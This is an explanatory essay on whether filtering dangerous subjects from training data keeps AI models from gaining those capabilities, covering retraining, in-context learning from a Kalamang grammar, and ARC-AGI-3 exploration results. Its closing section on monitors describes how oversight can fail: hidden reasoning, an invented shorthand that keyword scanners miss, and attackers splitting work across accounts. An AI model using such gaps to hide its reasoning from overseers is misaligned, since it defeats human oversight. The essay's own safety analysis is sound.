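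Why it works is not settled. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that suppression steps weaken medical predictions without specifying what should replace them, while ordinary training steps keep rebuilding useful predictions about everything else. When they tried objectives that did specify a replacement, such as giving every token equal probability, the models became less resistant at the same level of damage to general ability.

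These models' resistance to retraining does not come from a high loss at the start. Training software normally keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights and uses it to adjust the next change. In the main experiments, suppression and ordinary training had separate records. When they shared one in the smallest model, the loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47 on medical papers, and by 25.60 instead of 0.57 on biology papers. Yet the model needed no more retraining to recover, and nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps.

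Resistance also depends on when suppression begins. In small models, it was strongest when suppression began 60 percent of the way through pretraining. At 521 million parameters, starting at the beginning gave about 85 percent as much resistance as starting late and did less harm to other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a network must develop separate ways of handling medical and general text before suppression can damage one without the other, and that larger networks do so sooner.

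The method adds about 2 percent to pretraining computation and needs a third to a half more memory. It also does some harm to permitted knowledge. In the largest model, the loss on answers to general questions was 0.16 higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.03 higher after filtering alone, and the harm to biology knowledge was greater. The researchers used a gentler setting for this model than for the smaller ones. In tests on smaller models, stronger suppression eventually did much more damage to general predictions while adding little resistance.

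Someone who reverses the suppression may also get a damaged model. By the time the 521-million-parameter model had recovered on medical papers, its added loss on general questions had grown from 0.28 to 0.71. Although it had trained on 13 times as many PubMed tokens as a filtered model that had reached the same point, it was still worse at medical questions.

The protection is still small in absolute terms. 2.09 million tokens is about 200 papers of 10,000 tokens each, which one person could collect in a day. If a twentyfold gain in sample efficiency helped the suppressed model in proportion, restoring the capability would take only as much data as it now takes after filtering alone. When the researchers continued retraining the two largest models well past the target, to 8 million and 16 million tokens, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than document-filtered ones.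 But by the end they were no worse than models filtered token by token, which is a simpler method.

It is also uncertain whether the method would work on dangerous subjects. The researchers tested it on medicine, a large field with plenty of clearly medical pages to suppress. They pretrained each model only once and did not test how a less accurate classifier would affect the results. Mislabeling a harmless document does extra damage with this method, because the model may be trained against the document as well as failing to learn from it.

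*Deep Ignorance* describes a less successful attempt to go beyond filtering. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added these versions to the final stage of training. The false papers slowed retraining slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models enough to guess better, and that the papers, rewritten one at a time, did not present consistent false information.

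### Models above 7 billion parameters

The models in these studies have at most 6.9 billion parameters. By the estimate given earlier, leading models have about 5 trillion, or about 700 times as many. The U-shaped reversal that Rathi and Radford warn of might appear only in models that large.

*Deep Ignorance* tested models closest to that size, but they were all equally large, so its results can't show how the amount of new data needed to restore a capability changes with model size. Studies that compare sizes stop at 5 billion parameters for language models and 3 billion for protein models, and their results conflict on how that amount changes.

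Some larger models have been trained on filtered data, but the filter's effect is hard to measure without an unfiltered version for comparison. OpenAI, for example, has released no unfiltered version of its larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues point out the same problem with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

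A large company could afford to train two models with 70 billion parameters, one with data on a harmless specialist subject and one without it. It could then count how many tokens on that subject the second model needs to answer a fixed set of expert questions as well as the first. Training each model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of a training run of 10^26 operations. Repeating the experiment with smaller pairs of models and with older training algorithms would separate the effect of model size from the effect of better algorithms.

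## Learning a withheld domain while in use

Someone can get a filtered model to handle a withheld subject without retraining it, by pasting a document into the prompt or letting the model search the web. A system that can act may also try things out and learn from the results. Restrictions on training data don't cover any of these routes.

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, made learning from the prompt widely known. It could often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. It could also use an invented word correctly in a sentence when given a definition. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did, an early sign that this kind of learning becomes more sample-efficient with size.

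### Questions with the answer supplied

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether its filtered models could use hazardous biology that they had not learned in training. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the prompt included the abstract.

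Models with circuit breaking, the safeguard added after training, resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking therefore still protects when the information is in a supplied document, which filtering doesn't, but it withstands much less retraining than filtering does.

A model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a host could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research. The company would then need only one filtered model, instead of the two versions that Anthropic considered too expensive to train.

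These questions tested reading comprehension, since each abstract contained the answer. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that a person who can search for the right document could read it without a model, so the model would add little. This argument was stronger when models mainly answered questions. An agent that reads hundreds of papers overnight, reconciles their results and writes the analysis software does much more than find a passage. To do this in a withheld domain, it would have to build a working understanding of the domain from what it read.

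### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web, so for a language model it is close to a domain withheld from training with no leaks. For a test called Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

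The best models in that first study scored 44.7 out of 100 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with the correct one. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models got much of the way to human performance from the same small amount of data. However, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each test had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

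Aycock and colleagues then examined which parts of the book had helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammar explanations and gave different combinations to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scores also reflect word order, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length (words) | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
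|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Small set of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| All examples and word pairs in the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the examples. The explanations took up about four-fifths of the book, but adding them raised the score for translation into Kalamang by only 0.7 points over example sentences with word-by-word annotations. For translation into English, the whole book scored slightly worse than its examples alone. The word list, less than a tenth as long as the book, produced at least 70 percent of the book's improvement in each direction.

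No learner can infer a vocabulary, because it is a large set of arbitrary facts, so it makes sense that a word list helped so much. Grammar is regular, so a good enough learner could pick it up from either the explanations or the examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash evidently made little use of the explanations.

It also had trouble with long prompts. It translated into Kalamang better with the set of 800 words than with the whole book, which was more than 100 times as long. So the amount of text a model needs can depend heavily on whether someone has selected the relevant part. A search tool that returns a few well-chosen passages could be more useful to such a model than an entire library.

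The result is partly reassuring about data restrictions. A model of this kind could not turn a theoretical textbook into a practical skill without many worked examples, and for some dangerous procedures such examples may be rarer than general explanations. But the weakness seems to lie in how models use explanations, and that can improve. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that models benefit from grammar when the prompt includes a reliable analysis of how the rules apply, but still struggle to produce that analysis themselves.

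### Getting more from the same prompt

Developers can train a model to make better use of what it reads without teaching it the subject. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) had small models practise translating little-known languages with reference material in the prompt. A typical prompt contained 20 to 34 dictionary entries, five translated sentences and sometimes passages from a grammar book. In one version of the training, the model learned to reproduce the correct translations. In the other, it wrote out its reasoning and a translation, and reinforcement learning rewarded it more the closer its translation came to the correct one.

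The researchers then tested both versions on Kalamang and four other languages they had left out of this training. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Average of the five left-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Reproducing correct translations | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
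| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Training the model to reproduce translations worked best on the languages it practised, but made it worse on most of the others. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on unfamiliar languages by almost half. The reference material was the same in each case, so this is a direct example of a model learning more from a fixed amount of withheld material.

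A developer might give a model this training for ordinary reasons, such as helping it follow a customer's manuals. The skill could then carry over to documents from a withheld domain. However, the scores are still low, and translating into a new language differs from planning a laboratory procedure.

Larger models have become very good at working out small sets of unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without prior training, though a typical person might not solve them all.

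ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 60.4 percent in July. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles, since the format is well known. But each puzzle has its own rule, and the best models now usually find it from a few examples.

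A model that can infer a puzzle's rule from three examples may still need thousands of documents to learn virology, because virology contains thousands of rules and many arbitrary facts. These scores suggest that finding the pattern in a few examples is no longer the main obstacle. Having the right examples and keeping track of everything they imply may matter more.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

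Filtering makes material about a subject rare, which should reduce what a model remembers from training much more than what it can work out from a prompt. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, studied both kinds of learning in people and in very small transformers.

Each trial showed a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with one of the pictures repeated in the centre. The right answer was the number three steps clockwise from that picture in the ring. Learners were not told the rule, but they found out after each answer whether it was right. They could succeed by discovering the rule, which is learning in context, or by memorising the number that went with each picture, which is learning in weights.

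The researchers varied how often each picture appeared, making the frequency of the k-th most common picture proportional to 1/k^α. All pictures were equally common at α = 0, while one picture made up about 92 percent of trials at α = 4. They then tested learners on new pictures, which required the rule, and on familiar pictures without the usual clues, which required memory. Guessing would score about 10 percent.

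| Training | Learner | New pictures (rule) | Familiar pictures (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All pictures equally common | Transformers | about 100% | about chance |
| A few pictures dominate | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| A few pictures dominate | Transformers | about chance | near 100% |

Both people and networks learned to use the context when training examples varied, and to rely on memory when examples repeated. With a balanced mixture, they learned to do both. People did better if they saw varied examples early in training, but the order made no such difference for transformers.

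If large language models work the same way, filtering out a subject can remove the repetition a model needs to remember it, but leaves the variety that trains the model to learn from context. That variety comes from the whole corpus, so removing one subject hardly reduces it. The networks in this study had only two layers, so it is uncertain whether the result extends to large models, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used the abstracts well, which is consistent with it.

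In some trials, a familiar picture had a different number in the ring than it had in training. Learners trained on varied pictures used the number in the ring instead of the one they had memorized. A large model that did the same would follow a correct document in its prompt over false information that a developer had planted in its training data.

However, learning in context doesn't always make better use of the data than training does. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the Kalamang book's example sentences. With no reference material in its prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 18.5 when translating into Kalamang and 23.0 into English. The ordinary chat version, with the same sentences in its prompt, scored 7.3 and 22.9. A small specialised translation model, fine-tuned on the same sentences, came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in its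 prompt when translating into Kalamang. Forethought's view that in-context learning is far more sample-efficient than training may therefore hold only for models that are good at using long prompts.

The two methods also work well together. When the prompt contained example sentences with word-by-word annotations, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 28.8 and 33.1, compared with 20.3 and 24.7 for the chat version. The same combination of retraining and supplied text defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer who measures resistance to each method separately could therefore overestimate how much data is needed to restore a capability.

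A model also loses what it learned in context once the text is removed, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. Gemini 1.5 Flash could take a million tokens, enough for several books like the Kalamang grammar but not for the 11 million tokens in the earlier example of a science graduate's reading. Agents get around these limits by keeping notes and looking things up again.

Researchers are also developing ways to store what a model has read in a compact or permanent form. *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026) both use Kalamang as a test. *SIEVE* aims to move the content of a 50,000-token version of the grammar and about 375 sentence pairs into the model's weights. If such methods work well, a model could read about a withheld subject once and keep the knowledge.

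### Building a domain model by acting

A system that can act can collect its own data, so it doesn't need anyone to supply documents. The domain model M depends on the data D. When a system explores, each action produces new data, so D grows as the planner works.

Model-based reinforcement learning uses this loop as follows:

1. The system acts and records each situation s, its action a, the reward r and the next situation s′.
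2. From these records, it trains a network f to predict the next situation and the reward, so that (s′, r) ≈ f(s, a). This network is the domain model.
3. Before each new action, it uses f to imagine several sequences of actions. It scores a sequence of n actions as r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1)rₙ + γ^n V(sₙ). Here γ is slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more, and V estimates the rewards still to come after the last imagined situation.
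4. It takes the first action of a high-scoring sequence, records what actually happens and improves f.

EfficientZero (2021), which learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score, showed how little real experience this can take. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), had 100,000 steps in each game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, its mean across games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It also went back over old records with its improved model to learn more from them without playing again.

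EfficientZero V2 still did badly at some games with rare rewards and long sequences of actions. If a game gives no points until the player has found a key, crossed a room and opened a door, random exploration may never produce a reward to learn from. People know what keys and doors are for, so they know what to try. A system with no knowledge of a withheld domain could have the same trouble, unless its general knowledge helped it make good guesses about where to start.

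Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to comparing such systems with people on real experience alone. He argues that the systems also practise inside their own models of the domain, and that this practice should count in explaining how they learned. But he accepts that the technique is useful when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce. That is the relevant case for a data restriction, because a developer can withhold only real examples, not those a system generates itself.

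An AI system can replace some of its practice at a task with watching recordings of it. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside the simulator. It became the first system to obtain diamonds, a difficult goal in the game, without playing the real game during training. Only 100 hours of the recordings needed labels showing the players' key presses and mouse movements. With those labels, it learned most of what it could have learned about the effects of actions if all the recordings had been labelled. If the same held for laboratory work, a system might learn much of a practical skill from a large collection of ordinary video and a small amount of annotated footage.

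### Learning unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people

Unlike Atari systems, which start with almost no knowledge, today's language models bring a great deal of knowledge to a new situation. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests how well they use it. A player enters an unfamiliar two-dimensional game with no instructions and must discover its rules, its goal and how to reach that goal. The games use no language and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

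Scores rose from 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in early July to 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 at the start of September. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 percent.

The test software accounts for part of this rise. The standard version keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down, while another version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored up to 62.7 percent with the standard version and 99.9 percent with the other. OpenAI had earlier described a similar effect in *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with the standard version at 81.2 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 percent.

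The number of actions a player takes measures sample efficiency, since each action gives the player one more observation of the game. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. An earlier scoring rule used the second-best player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could distort that standard. With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

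Like learner C in the first section, Astra needed few examples but a lot of computation to do this. The run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Practice on similar games may also have helped, since 25 demonstration games are public.

Astra's notes show it building a model of the domain. It recorded the objects, their positions and the rules governing them, then used these to plan sequences of moves. When ARC Prize also let it write software, it wrote programs tailored to each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

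Other developers build such checks into their agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Tycho, an agent that writes a runnable model of each game, tries to find observations that contradict the model, and then uses it to plan. Tycho scored 100 percent on the public demonstration games in July. Another agent, Retrodict, can't take its next action until it has shown that a proposed rule explains everything it has seen. Both agents learn more from each observation by using more computation on it.

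### Exploration outside games

These results weaken any data restriction on a system that can try things out in the withheld domain. If the board-game program in the opening example could connect to a Go server that rejected illegal moves and announced the winner, it could work out the missing rules by playing. To keep it from learning Go, the engineer would have to block the server as well as filter the archive.

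Real domains are harder to explore than ARC-AGI-3 games, which have fixed rules and no element of chance. In a laboratory, the same procedure can succeed one day and fail the next, so a system would have to repeat it to learn whether a change had helped. A failed experiment may also use up scarce material, injure someone or attract attention.

The speed of each trial matters even more. Suppose a system needs 1,000 trials, one after another, to learn a technique. That takes 17 minutes at one trial a second and 19 years at one a week. A system that needed 51.7 percent fewer trials would save about nine minutes in the first case and ten years in the second. Running trials in parallel would shorten the time, but only when they don't depend on each other's results.

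Better sample efficiency matters most where each trial is slow or expensive. In software, even an inefficient learner may succeed by running enough trials. In biology, a large enough gain in efficiency could make a project feasible that would otherwise take decades. Control over laboratories, materials and automated equipment would then matter more than what the model's training data contained.

### What monitors can see

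Rathi and Radford expect a filtered model to produce more that monitoring software can detect, because it has to reason at length. Learning during use also leaves traces that a company hosting the model can record, such as search queries, documents added to the prompt and an agent's actions. A model that had learned the same material in training might give a dangerous answer in one short reply.

People can already learn a lot from such records. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing its games, with the models' written reasoning shown beside each move. A safety team could use the same method to check whether an agent is piecing together a dangerous procedure and stop it before the last step.

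The records of the best-performing systems are less readable. Astra's highest score depended on reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. OpenAI may be able to inspect it, so this is mainly a problem for outside auditors. But even Astra's visible notes used a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone who had followed the game could tell that this describes changes to two coloured mechanisms. Software that scans millions of conversations for dangerous terms would find nothing in such a note.

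Greater efficiency also leaves less to monitor. On the games that Astra solved with both versions of the test software, it used 49 percent fewer tokens when it could keep its hidden reasoning. In the Kalamang test, 800 words of examples were more useful for translating in one direction than the entire book. If later models need only a page of material and a few lines of reasoning to learn part of a withheld subject, they will leave much shorter records than today's models. The earlier experiments on inference also suggest that a model can reach simple conclusions without writing anything down.

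Even a complete and readable record may not reveal what the user intends. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could give a model the same papers and ask many of the same questions. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts or companies so that no single monitor sees the whole plan. Restricting sensitive databases to vetted users would help with material that isn't public, but not with papers that anyone can download.

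For now, open-weight models, which anyone can run without monitoring, seem much worse at learning by exploration. In October 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, scored 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But in July, OpenAI's best score was only slightly higher, and less than two months later GPT-6 nearly completed the test.
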